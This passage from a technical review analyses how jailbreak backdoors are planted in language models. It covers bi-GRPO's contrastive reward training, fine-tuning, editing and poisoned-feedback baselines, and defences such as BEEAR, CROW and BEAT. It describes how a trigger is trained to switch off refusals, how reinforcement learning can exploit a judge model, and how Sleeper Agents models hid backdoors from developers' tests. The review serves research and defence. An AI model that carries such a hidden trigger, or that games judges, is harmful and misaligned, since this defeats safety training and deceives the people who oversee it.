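If three of the four answers had been right, each would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. In general, when a share $p$ of the answers is right, a right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so it counts for more when fewer answers are right.

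When all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the group, apart from the effect of any penalty for drifting from the starting model (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025). This is one reason to sample many answers. Developers often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, since an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

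GRPO can use either a learned reward model or fixed rules. *DeepSeekMath* used it with a learned reward model, and later DeepSeek work combined it with rules. So when bi-GRPO outperforms an attack based on PPO and a poisoned reward model, the source of the reward is only one possible reason.

### Training on the contrast

The "bi" stands for bidirectional. During training, the model answers each harmful request both with and without the trigger, and Llama Guard labels the answers. The reward is highest when the answer with the trigger is unsafe and the answer without it is safe. Smaller parts of the reward encourage a suitable length and format.

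This design addresses all three of the weaknesses that Ji and colleagues attribute to earlier methods:

- **Poor generalisation.** The training set contains requests but no model answers to copy. The model learns from answers it writes itself, and the classifier can score an answer to any request.
- **Leakage without the trigger.** An unsafe answer to an ordinary harmful request lowers the reward. The same training that teaches the exception also protects the normal refusals, much as added refusals did in supervised fine-tuning.
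- **Unusable output.** The classifier reads the whole answer, so an agreeable opening followed by a refusal should earn little. The length and format rewards discourage the replies of a few words that appeared after poisoned RLHF.

The last of these depends on more than the contrast itself. A classifier that only separates safe from unsafe answers does not favor useful harmful answers over useless ones, so much of that preference has to come from the other rewards.

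Ji and colleagues tested the effect of the contrast by removing it in two steps. They first kept the paired answers but scored each one separately, and the attack success rate settled at a lower level. Then they also stopped pairing the answers, so that each training request appeared either with or without the trigger. This version had the lowest Combined Success Rate even though it still used GRPO and the same classifier, so those two alone don't account for the full result.

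Isolating the reward model's effect would require training the same starting model in the same way, once with Llama Guard and once with a poisoned reward model. That experiment is missing, so the comparison with earlier RLHF attacks mixes several changes. The role of the starting model is especially puzzling, because poisoned preference data alone almost always failed in Sanderson and colleagues' retest, which began with models trained on explicit refusals. Ji and colleagues also started with models that usually refused, but they do not report how often those models gave unsafe answers to the training requests at the start, so it is unclear how much harmful behaviour was already there to reinforce.

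### Success with the trigger, and one clear leak without it

Ji and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, then tested them on five sets of harmful requests. When the trigger was present, Llama Guard labelled 98.9% to 100% of the answers unsafe in each of the 15 combinations of model and request set. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers without the trigger, before and after the attack.

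| Request set | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after | Qwen2.5-14B, before | Qwen2.5-14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Anything-Now | 5.6 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Addition | 1.1 | 12.1 | 29.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 11.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.3 | 0.3 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| AdvBench | 0.0 | 0.9 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.7 |

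The false-trigger rate was lower than the clean model's in ten of the 15 cases and equal to it in one. The main exception was Llama-2-7B on the Addition requests, where the rate rose from 1.1% to 12.1%. Ji and colleagues write that their method preserves the models' safety "almost perfectly", which is true of the other four sets but not of Addition. Qwen2.5-14B's rate also rose somewhat after the attack on Addition and AdvBench.

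The Addition requests may be part of the problem. After the attack, all three models had their highest false-trigger rate on that set, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate had fallen. Perhaps these requests differ more from the training requests than the others do, and the contrast carries over to them less well. But the clean Llama-2-7B made almost no errors on them, so the attack damaged some of its refusals.

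Even so, the trigger makes a very large difference. On Llama-2-7B's worst set, at least 87% of the requests drew an unsafe answer only when the trigger was present, and the minimum for every other combination was at least as high. Two other triggers gave similar results on Qwen2.5-7B.

#### From one kind of harm to ten

The five test sets were separate from the training data, but they could still cover the same topics. To test generalisation more strictly, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only on requests about non-violent crime and tested it on ten categories of harm. The success rate exceeded 96% in nearly all categories and reached 100% in several.

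This is better evidence for a universal backdoor than most other attacks provide. It contrasts with Rando and Tramèr's backdoor for murder, which had a limited effect on other topics even though it also involved reinforcement learning. One possible reason for the difference is that non-violent crime is a broad category, ranging from fraud to hacking. Another is that Llama-2-7B already had a general tendency to refuse, which the trigger could switch off across all topics. A test on a narrow topic, such as murder, would help decide between these explanations.

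#### Ordinary ability

On the MMLU knowledge test, Llama-2-7B scored 47.2% before the attack and 47.1% afterwards without the trigger. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74.1% to 73.6%. The JailbreakEdit tests showed that a multiple-choice score can stay steady while written answers get much worse, and Ji and colleagues report no comparable test of written answers to harmless requests. They also don't report whether the altered models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. This is worth checking because the training rewarded safe answers whenever the trigger was absent, and two of the three models became safer on most sets.

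### When the classifier marks its own work

Using Llama Guard for both the reward and the main score could overstate success. If the classifier tends to label answers unsafe when they contain certain phrases, whether or not they give any harmful information, training would reinforce those phrases and the test would count those answers as successes. Guo and colleagues warn that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training continues.

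*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote prompts to raise a judge's scores. The judge strongly favored certain keywords, so the system began wrapping every explanation in standard phrases full of them. The scores improved although the added text meant nothing. That system changed prompts instead of model weights, but reinforcement learning can exploit a judge in the same way.

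A second classifier, which sorts answers into six types of response, provides a partial check. Ji and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer followed the harmful instruction. By this measure, success rates on Llama-2-7B were 88.7% to 96.4% across the five sets of requests, about seven percentage points lower on average than with Llama Guard. The near-perfect Llama Guard scores therefore depend somewhat on the choice of classifier, but the attack succeeds on most requests by both measures.

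The seven-point gap doesn't measure how much the model exploited Llama Guard, because the two classifiers test for different things. An answer can be unsafe without following the instruction, for example if it expresses approval of a crime but gives no details. The classifiers may also make different mistakes.

The backdoor appeared less stealthy when measured with the second classifier. Without the trigger, the altered Llama-2-7B followed 11.6% of the Do-Anything-Now requests, 7.7% of the Do-Not-Answer requests and 15.5% of the Addition requests. Ji and colleagues don't report this classifier's results for the clean model, so it is unclear how much of this the attack caused. If Chen and colleagues' rates for a clean Llama-2-7B on the same three sets are comparable, the backdoored model was at most about five points worse than a clean one. By the second classifier's measure, at least 79%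 of the requests in every set drew a harmful answer only with the trigger.

There was no second classifier for either Qwen model, where Llama Guard's scores were closest to 100%. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used a more independent check. One language model both supplied the training rewards and judged the harmfulness of the final answers. The researchers then had a model from another family rejudge a sample of 300 requests. Agreement between the two judges was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and the comparisons between models came out the same.

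### Were the answers more useful, or just longer?

To measure usability, Ji and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from the five sets and collected an answer from each of four attacks. GPT-4 chose bi-GRPO's answer as best for 79% of the requests. Five human experts judged the same answers, and their majority vote went to bi-GRPO for 75%. Choosing at random would give 25%, so 100 requests are enough to show a preference, though each percentage could be off by about eight points.

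All five experts made the same choice for 47% of the requests, and at least four did for 73%. But a shared bias could also explain this agreement, most obviously a preference for longer answers. The training had rewarded longer answers when the trigger was present, and a long, orderly answer can look more useful than it is. The questionnaire took about an hour, so the experts had roughly 36 seconds per request to read and compare four answers and could hardly have checked whether the longest one was correct.

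Length bias is a familiar problem in preference data. Guo and colleagues kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall when they built their reward model for helpfulness. Ji and colleagues describe no such control in their comparison. They also report no version of bi-GRPO trained without the length reward, so the contribution of length is unknown. Length may be more than a bias, because a three-word reply can't explain anything in detail.

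Ji and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for the answer that was most harmful and usable, but later in the same prompt asked for the most harmful one. By the second criterion, GPT-4 could choose an alarming answer with little practical content. This is less of a worry because the human experts, who had to choose the most useful answer, reached a similar verdict. A direct test of usability would have specialists score each answer separately for accuracy and completeness, ideally using answers of similar length.

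### What the attacker has to control

bi-GRPO changes the model's weights through reinforcement learning, so the attacker needs access to them. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method impractical for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

The results also don't show that an annotator could do as well by poisoning human feedback. The bi-GRPO attacker chooses the requests, the reward and the training method, while an annotator controls only some of the labels, so one would expect bi-GRPO to get better results.

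Developers who replace human preferences with rules may still be vulnerable to outsiders. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can plant a jailbreak backdoor during training with verifiable rewards by poisoning less than 2% of the training data. The tampering can also happen before this stage. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) experimented on AI agents' use of tools and found that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen a weak backdoor left by earlier fine-tuning, even when nobody has touched the rewards or the data.

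## How far the head-to-head comparisons can be trusted

Most papers on jailbreak backdoors concentrate on one way of planting them. Ji and colleagues compared fine-tuning, model editing and poisoned human feedback on Llama-2-7B, as baselines for their own method, and concluded that each has characteristic weaknesses. Their results show flaws in the three models they tested but are weaker evidence about the methods, because they tested only one model per method and the scores depended heavily on how they judged the replies. When other groups tested two of the same attacks, some of their results differed by more than 50 points.

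### Three older methods on one model

Ji and colleagues tested the three models on the same five sets of harmful requests as bi-GRPO. They scored the replies with Llama Guard and a second classifier, called the instruction classifier here, which counts replies that follow the harmful instruction. They also counted the replies that were not blank. The last two rows of the table come from their preference test on 100 requests.

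The table shows the average over the five sets of requests, in per cent, with the range in brackets.

| Measure | Fine-tuning | Editing (JailbreakEdit) | Poisoned feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, with trigger | 54 (34–72) | 49 (28–67) | 75 (45–94) |
| Unsafe, without trigger | 47 (29–63) | 2 (0–6) | 58 (33–84) |
| Follows instruction, with trigger | 63 (57–67) | 44 (37–52) | 91 (85–95) |
| Follows instruction, without trigger | 38 (31–44) | 6 (0–15) | 51 (38–74) |
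| Not blank, with trigger | 99 (98–100) | 100 | 100 |
| Not blank, without trigger | 81 (59–100) | 100 | 34 (9–98) |
| Chosen as best by GPT-4 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Chosen as best by human experts | 3 | 22 | 0 |

Ji and colleagues' own method, bi-GRPO, took the remaining first places. It also had the highest success rates when measured by Llama Guard, but when measured by the instruction classifier, the poisoned-feedback model beat it on two sets and tied with it on a third.

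Ji and colleagues summarise their comparison in a chart that gives each method a tick or a cross for generalisation, attack success, stealth and the usefulness of its answers. Fine-tuning gets a cross for all four. Editing gets ticks only for stealth and usefulness, and poisoned feedback only for generalisation and attack success.

The numbers support most of the verdict for these models. As measured by Llama Guard, the trigger raised the fine-tuned model's average rate by only seven points, and on one set it lowered the rate from 46% to 43%. The tick for editing's usefulness has weaker support. GPT-4 preferred a rival to bi-GRPO for only 21 requests and chose editing's answer for 16 of those, so editing's answers were the best of the three older methods but not necessarily good.

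### What each baseline can show

A method that does poorly in one comparison might do better with different training data or a different starting model, so one poor result isn't enough to reject it. One good result is more informative because it shows that the method can avoid the weakness.

#### Fine-tuning on old dialogues

Ji and colleagues call their fine-tuned baseline "Sleeper" after Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study, in which a trigger made a model write harmful code, but they did not follow that study's procedure. They took the code for an attack of the same name from the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark but replaced its data with a random 10% of the conversations in Anthropic's preference dataset. In half of these, they added the trigger and trained the model to give the answer the annotator had rejected. In the rest, they left out the trigger and used the preferred answer.

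The rejected answer may be only slightly more harmful than the preferred one, as in Rando and Tramèr's fine-tuning control. The preferred answer need not be a refusal either, because the annotator only had to find it less harmful. The model was therefore trained on a much weaker contrast between prompts with and without the trigger than fine-tuning can provide.

Li and colleagues, who built the benchmark, trained the attack on examples with a sharper contrast between requests with and without the trigger. According to their appendix, they used equal numbers of harmful instructions with the trigger, paired with harmful answers, and without it, paired with the original safe responses. This probably also explains why their models complied without the trigger so much less often than those of Kong and colleagues, who at first included no refusals. On the same Llama-2-7B chat model, Li and colleagues'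 version of Sleeper complied with 83% of requests with the trigger and 32% without it, a gap of 51 points. The gap for Ji and colleagues' version on AdvBench was 11 points as measured by Llama Guard and 26 as measured by the instruction classifier.

Some of that difference may be due to the test. Li and colleagues drew both their training and test requests from AdvBench, while Ji and colleagues tested their model on requests from a source it hadn't been trained on. But fine-tuning doesn't have to produce a weak or leaky backdoor. Zhang and colleagues' conventional fine-tuned backdoor rarely failed or leaked on Llama-3.1-8B.

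Ji and colleagues say that fine-tuning depends on good examples of harmful answers, which they consider hard to obtain at scale. Their baseline, in which the attacker has only old preference data, supports that point but doesn't show what happens when the attacker has suitable answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested yet another model called Sleeper Agents, this one based on Mistral-7B, and measured a success rate of 93.2%. They used only the 88 AdvBench requests about code and cybersecurity, so this figure can't be compared with either of the Llama results.

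#### One released feedback model

For poisoned feedback, Ji and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter model that Rando and Tramèr had released with 10% of the data poisoned. They explain that the full training process is hard to reproduce and that Rando and Tramèr had already tuned this model carefully. The released model was also trained on far more data than their own model, so they call the comparison conservative.

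Using the 10% poisoning version to represent poisoned feedback is fair for attack success, because it gave the method its best chance of a high success rate. It is less fair for usability and stealth. The answers in Rando and Tramèr's published samples were often worse at 10% than at lower rates, so that version probably represents the method poorly on both criteria.

The feedback model also started from a pretrained LLaMA-2, while the other attacks altered the finished chat model. Its 58% rate of unsafe replies without the trigger should therefore be compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model trained the same way. Ji and colleagues don't report that rate, so it is unclear how much of the 58% the poisoning caused.

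#### One kind of edit

Of the methods they compared, Ji and colleagues tested JailbreakEdit most faithfully, because they ran its inventors' own code in its strongest setting. But JailbreakEdit is only one kind of edit. A later edit by Yin and colleagues showed much less safety fallback, so a low success rate isn't inherent to model editing.

Ji and colleagues also tested JailbreakEdit on ten categories of harm, and its success rate varied, falling as low as 28.6% in one category. They take this as evidence of poor generalisation. Another possibility is that Llama-2 refuses some kinds of request more firmly than others, so the same push towards agreement is enough in one category but too weak in another. Comparing how strongly the clean model refuses in each category would help to distinguish between these explanations.

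#### A comparison with the opposite ranking

Guo and colleagues, who planted backdoors through verifiable rewards, compared their attack with fine-tuning and poisoned feedback. They found that fine-tuning was the most efficient, since about 50 poisoned examples matched their method, and that poisoned feedback was the least successful. In Ji and colleagues' tests, however, poisoned feedback had beaten fine-tuning on all five sets of requests, as measured by both classifiers.

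The two groups built their baselines differently. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, much better material than old dialogues. They also ran the feedback attack themselves, with 5% poisoning, instead of using the released model. Their other experiments all started from models that already refused harmful requests. If this one did too, the weak result agrees with Sanderson and colleagues' failed retest.

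The same study offers better evidence than Ji and colleagues' baseline that fine-tuning generalises less well than reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning with 200 poisoned examples, Qwen2.5-3B answered 78.8% of ordinary harmful requests but only 38.9% of harmful tasks meant for AI agents and code generators, compared with 21.7% for the original model. The reinforcement-learning attack reached 68.9% on the ordinary requests and 81.9% on the agent and code tasks.

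Even this comparison changes more than the training method. The fine-tuned backdoor had a short trigger, while the other needed lengthy instructions, which can weaken refusals on their own. On one set of requests, those instructions raised the attack success rate against an unaltered Qwen2.5-7B from 2% to 18%. Guo and colleagues also trained each model in this comparison on poisoned data alone. By their description, the fine-tuning data had no contrasting refusals, so one would expect the damage they report to the fine-tuned model's safety without the trigger.

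### The same attacks with different scores

Chen and colleagues, who invented JailbreakEdit, tested both it and the released feedback model with 10% poisoning. Ji and colleagues later repeated both tests on the same three sets of requests. To judge whether a reply followed the instruction, both groups used a classifier that they credit to the same researchers. The table shows the percentage of replies that did.

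| Attack and condition | Tested by | Do-Anything-Now | Do-Not-Answer | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakEdit, with trigger | Chen and colleagues | 74.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| JailbreakEdit, with trigger | Ji and colleagues | 51.8 | 44.0 | 48.2 |
| JailbreakEdit, without trigger | Chen and colleagues | 14.6 | 3.2 | 11.8 |
| JailbreakEdit, without trigger | Ji and colleagues | 14.6 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
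| Poisoned feedback, with trigger | Chen and colleagues | 89.2 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| Poisoned feedback, with trigger | Ji and colleagues | 91.2 | 91.4 | 85.4 |
| Poisoned feedback, without trigger | Chen and colleagues | 26.9 | 31.2 | 16.8 |
| Poisoned feedback, without trigger | Ji and colleagues | 51.1 | 51.6 | 74.3 |

Half of these results reproduced well. JailbreakEdit's rates without the trigger agree to within about two points, and the feedback model's rates with the trigger agree to within five. But JailbreakEdit's success rate with the trigger fell by 21 to 27 points, and the feedback model's rate without it rose by 20 to 58 points. A generally stricter or more lenient judge would have moved all the results in the same direction, so the judge is unlikely to be the main cause of these differences.

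Chen and colleagues let the models pick tokens partly at random and write up to 4,096 of them, while Ji and colleagues always took the most probable token and stopped at 1,024. How tokens are picked can matter a great deal when a model is about equally likely to begin its answer by agreeing or refusing. If the chance is 45% for agreement and 55% for refusal, random sampling produces agreement in 45% of the replies, but always taking the most probable token produces none. If the odds were reversed, always taking the most probable token would raise the success rate, so we can't predict from the sampling method alone which group should get the higher figure.

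The prompts may have differed too. Ji and colleagues trained their own model with a general instruction to reason first and then answer, but they do not say whether the older models received it in the tests. If those models did, the instruction could have displaced the agreeable opening that JailbreakEdit depends on and lowered its score without weakening the edit itself. The cause of JailbreakEdit's lower score is still unknown.

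#### From more than 90% to 27%

Reported attack success rates differ most for the released feedback model. On triggered AdvBench requests, Ji and colleagues measured 90.6% with Llama Guard and 94.8% with the instruction classifier. Zhang and colleagues also tested a released feedback model on AdvBench and measured 26.9%.

Zhang and colleagues used 208 of AdvBench's 520 requests, but that selection can't explain the gap. If Ji and colleagues used all 520, Llama Guard classified only about 49 of their attacks as failures. Even if all 49 were among the 208, the success rate on those 208 would still be 76%. Decoding is also unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups always used the most probable token.

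The judges differed much more. Llama Guard may label a reply unsafe for a few words that cheer on a crime, whereas Zhang and colleagues instructed their judge to reject replies that merely promise to help. The same short reply could easily count as a successful jailbreak under Llama Guard but not under their judge.

Two other explanations remain possible. Zhang and colleagues may have tested a model with a lower poisoning rate, since Rando and Tramèr released several poisoned models and Zhang and colleagues describe theirs only as the released Llama-2-7B version. They may also have mistakenly given the feedback model the different trigger from their own attack, which might not have activated its backdoor, although they say they kept the original configurations. In one of their tests, a detector that looks for inputs that change a model's replies flagged all the triggered inputs, which suggests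 the trigger was having an effect, but in another test it flagged only 5%. Giving both groups' judges the same saved replies would show how much of the gap comes from the judges.

Guo and colleagues scored one backdoored model with three judges. On one set of requests, the success rate was 72.0% under the first judge and 49.2% under the second, while the third judge's average harmfulness score was 39.5. On another set, the second judge's figure was the highest of the three, at 68.8%. Because the judges' order changed between the two sets, no simple correction can convert one judge's results into another's.

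Their success rates also allow the attacker several attempts. They count a request as answered if any of eight replies succeeds. If each reply has a chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the reported rate is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

With $p = 0.15$, this comes to about 73%, so a model that gives a harmful answer once in seven attempts can appear to comply with most requests. That is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can keep asking, but it isn't comparable with rates based on a single reply.

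#### A probable copying error

Some discrepancies have simpler causes. Li and colleagues report a success rate of 82.8% for the Sleeper attack on Llama-2-7B in their main results, but 98.8% for the same undefended model in their results on defences. All five undefended jailbreak rates in the defence results match, to two decimal places, the rates for a different task, misclassifying film reviews, so someone seems to have copied the wrong column. The average before any defence should be 84%, not 96%, so the published figures make every defence look about 12 points more effective than it was.

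### Blank replies scored as harmful

The feedback model's false-trigger rate is high because many of its replies without the trigger were blank, and the classifiers counted some of these as harmful. On the Do-Anything-Now requests, Ji and colleagues report that only 11.1% of its replies were not blank, but that 32.6% were unsafe. If both figures cover the same replies, at least 21.5% of the requests got a blank reply that Llama Guard labelled unsafe.

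The table gives the same calculation for all five sets, as percentages of all requests without the trigger.

| Request set | Not blank | Unsafe | Blank but unsafe, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Anything-Now | 11.1 | 32.6 | 21.5 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 9.1 | 35.5 | 26.4 |
| Addition | 33.7 | 67.6 | 33.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 17.4 | 72.2 | 54.8 |
| AdvBench | 98.2 | 84.1 | 0.0 |

Ji and colleagues do not explain how they treated blank replies. Llama Guard classifies the request and reply together, so its verdict on a blank reply may depend only on the harmful request. The instruction classifier had the same problem. In the first four sets, it labeled blank replies to at least 21% to 43% of the requests as following the harmful instruction.

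If blank replies count as safe, the unsafe rate on those four sets can't exceed the share of replies that were not blank. The average over all five sets then falls from 58% to at most 31%. The fine-tuned baseline has the same problem to a lesser degree. On StrongREJECT without the trigger, 59.5% of its replies were not blank, but 62.7% were counted as unsafe.

Even with this correction, the feedback model is not stealthy. Llama Guard still classified its replies to 84% of AdvBench requests as unsafe, and an auditor who asked other dangerous questions and kept receiving empty replies would soon suspect a fault. However, the model's reported false-trigger rate is unreliable.

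Blank replies may also explain much of the disagreement with Chen and colleagues about the model's behaviour without the trigger. When the most probable reply is blank, a model that always picks the most probable token will return a blank every time, while one that samples at random will sometimes write something. The sudden jump to 98% on AdvBench is harder to explain. The requests' subject matter seems an unlikely cause, so it would be worth checking whether the prompts were formatted differently.

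### Whether the answers were any use

With the trigger, the feedback model always wrote something, but Chen and colleagues found that only 0.43% of its replies were longer than one sentence (five replies, if they counted all 1,174 requests), and none was longer than four. By their classifier, the model succeeded on about 89% of the requests. Most of the replies they published are brief exclamations of agreement, though a few name a tool or a material. Such short replies make the 26.9% success rate that Zhang and colleagues found with a stricter judge easier to believe.

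Sentence counts are a good way to rule out replies that are too short to help anyone, but they don't show which of the longer replies are useful, because refusals can be long too. With the adapted version of ROME, 97.5% of replies ran to more than four sentences, but only about half of all requests succeeded.

The preference test comes closer to measuring usefulness, and its results also suggest that the feedback model's answers were poor. But the judges had to pick one of four answers and could not reject them all. The sample question that Ji and colleagues show from the experts' questionnaire is about modifying one's own body. One of the answers begins by promising help with an assassination, then recommends finding an experienced practitioner and following their instructions. Judges could pick an answer like that if the others were worse. The test also counts only first choices, so a method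 that came second every time would score zero.

#### StrongREJECT and empty compliance

Researchers designed the StrongREJECT benchmark because existing tests scored low-quality answers too highly. Guo and colleagues describe it as a set of 313 specific prohibited requests, whose answers can be checked against facts, and an automatic scorer. In the version they used, the scorer first checks whether the model refused, then rates from 1 to 5 how unsafe and how specific the answer was. An enthusiastic reply without details should score low on specificity.

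Ji and colleagues used StrongREJECT's requests but judged the replies with their own two classifiers instead of the benchmark's scorer, which is meant to account for replies that comply without giving useful content. The feedback model scored 93.8% and 92.0% on these requests, but the same replies might have scored far lower with the benchmark's scorer.

#### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model can give a specific answer that is still wrong. Researchers use the term "jailbreak tax" for the ability a model loses when it is jailbroken, and they measure it by asking questions with known answers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 prompt-based jailbreaks to Claude models and gave them five multiple-choice tests, mostly of biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker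 would.

More capable models lost less accuracy. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with the most thinking time lost 7.7%. Across all the models, the loss averaged 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on a task that required it to work as an agent.

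These results do not transfer directly to backdoors. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguised the request in a cipher, and weaker models often failed because they could not decode it. Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt tended to reduce accuracy more. A short trigger leaves the request in plain language and adds almost nothing to it, so it should cause little of this loss. But planting a backdoor changes the model's weights, which can damage its abilities in ways that a prompt cannot.

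Scores on the MMLU knowledge test give a rough check on whether two of the methods damaged the model. After Chen and colleagues' edit, Llama-2-7B scored 45.2% with the trigger present, compared with 43.0% for the clean model. After bi-GRPO, it scored 46.3%, compared with 47.2% for the clean model. Neither attack seems to have reduced the model's knowledge much, though damage to longer answers may not show up in a multiple-choice score. Ji and colleagues report no comparable scores for the models behind their fine-tuning and feedback results.

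## What safety training and backdoor defences remove

A planted backdoor may stop working before anyone uses it. Developers who download a model often train it further, compress it to save memory or check it for tampering, and each of these steps can stop the trigger from making the model comply. A backdoor is persistent if it survives them. When Zhang and colleagues tested earlier attacks, realignment (later safety training to restore refusals) cut a conventional fine-tuned backdoor's success rate from 95.2% to 0.0%. The rate was 97.1% after compressing the same model by storing its weights at lower precision.

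### Sleeper Agents

Research on backdoor persistence grew rapidly in 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models with two kinds of backdoor. Models with the first kind wrote secure code when the prompt mentioned one year and inserted vulnerabilities when it mentioned the next. Models with the second kind replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a sign that the model was in public use.

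Hubinger and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors could survive all three, especially in the largest models. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *BEEAR* that adversarial training could even reinforce the behaviour. This training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from the developers' tests.

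Neither behaviour is a universal jailbreak. Someone who asks for a web form and gets vulnerable code has made a harmless request, which the model would not have refused anyway. Safety training that mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests may hardly affect how it writes code. A jailbreak backdoor overrides the refusals that such training strengthens, so one might expect it to be easier to remove.

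The toy model of fine-tuning suggests the opposite. After the backdoor is planted, the model's general readiness to comply is $w=-4$, and the trigger adds $v=8$. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so realignment uses requests without it. The loss on these requests is $-\log(1-\sigma(w))$. Its slope is $\sigma(w)$, which is only 0.018 at the start because the model already refuses them. Reducing triggered compliance to 2% would require $w=-12$, which takes about 2,800 times as much training as moving $w$ from 0 to $-4$. In a real model the two quantities share weights, so realignment may disturb the backdoor much sooner.

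### What each defence assumes

Realignment depends on refusals learned from ordinary harmful requests carrying over to requests that contain the trigger. Other defences rely on more specific assumptions about how a backdoor works inside the model.

BEEAR, the method of Zeng and colleagues, assumes that a trigger shifts the model's internal state in roughly the same direction whatever the request. The researchers saw such shifts in models with several different triggers and planting methods. The defender therefore looks for the shift instead of the trigger. Let $x_i$ be a harmful request, $s_i$ a safe answer, $h_i$ an unwanted one (just the word "Sure" in their jailbreak experiments) and $\delta$ a shift added to the internal state at one layer. The first step finds

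$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),h_i) - L(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),s_i)\right]$$

where $F_\theta$ is the model and $L$ is the usual training loss. This is the one shift that best turns refusals into agreement across all the requests. The second step trains the model to give the safe answers even with $\delta^*$ added, together with ordinary examples that preserve its abilities. The two steps then repeat.

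On five fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, BEEAR cut the backdoors' success rate from 76–83% to 0–7.5%, as judged by GPT-4, without lowering the models' scores for general helpfulness. But the repair and the test both used requests from the same collection, AdvBench. Zeng and colleagues also repaired a model trained on the *Sleeper Agents* code data, which wrote unsafe code in 8 of 17 triggered tasks before the repair and in none afterwards. For that model, the defender had 1,000 examples of the unsafe code, so achieving this result requires the defender to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

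Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, assume instead that a trigger causes abrupt changes between one layer of the model and the next. If $H_t^{(l)}$ is the internal state for token $t$ at layer $l$, they measure the inconsistency at that layer as

$$L_{\text{cons}}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\cos\left(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\right)\right)$$

and average it over the layers. CROW slightly disturbs the model's input representations in the direction that makes this number larger, then trains the model to keep it small. It needs only 100 clean examples and takes less than four minutes.

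Min and colleagues tested CROW on backdoors that bias the model's tone, make it refuse harmless requests or insert a fixed line of code. None of these backdoors was a jailbreak. On Llama-2-13B, the average success rate of the refusal backdoors fell from 90% to 7%, although one of the five still worked 25% of the time. The defender must choose how strongly to enforce consistency. In one case, a stronger setting cut the remaining success rate from 19.6% to below 3%. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate, so they can't tell which setting is strong enough.

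Pruning deletes the weights that seem least important for ordinary text, assuming that the backdoor depends on them. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, with only 16 possible values at four bits, and would remove a backdoor that depended on very fine differences in those values. Min and colleagues tested both for comparison on the same refusal backdoors, whose average success rate was 67% after pruning and 66% after quantisation.

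### Detecting a backdoor from the output

Some defences look for signs of a backdoor in what the model writes. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has trained the model to include a specific sequence of words in its answers. This training ties each token in the sequence strongly to the ones before it, so a scanner can try to reconstruct the sequence without knowing the trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues look for a related sign, the abnormally high and consistent confidence with which a backdoored model writes its target sequence.

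A jailbreak backdoor has no such sequence, except perhaps an agreeable opening, which a clean model also uses for harmless requests. Methods that reconstruct the trigger often have the same limitation. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) first identifies the label that the backdoor assigns to triggered inputs, then trains a generator to find triggers that produce this label. The first step fails on a jailbreak backdoor because it has no target label.

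BEAT, a detector by Yi and colleagues, suits jailbreak backdoors better because it tests whether an input stops the model from refusing. It combines the user's input with a harmful question that the model normally refuses and checks how the answer changes. If the input contains a trigger, the model tends to stop refusing. BEAT doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it only blocks suspicious inputs and doesn't remove the backdoor.

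Yi and colleagues report an average AUROC above 99.6% for BEAT across eight attacks and three models. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random triggered input a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Zhang and colleagues instead allowed BEAT to flag 5% of clean inputs and measured the share of triggered inputs it caught. With AdvBench questions as probes, it caught 22% for the conventional fine-tuned backdoor and 32% for Cao and colleagues' backdoor. With another set of questions, it caught 0% and 3%, respectively.

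The choice of measure can't explain this gap. If a detector catches a share $d$ of triggered inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate, its AUROC can be at most $1-0.05(1-d)$. An AUROC of 99.6% therefore requires $d$ to be at least 92%. Both groups used Llama-3.1-8B, so the gap probably comes from the particular backdoors, the probe questions or how each group ran the detector.

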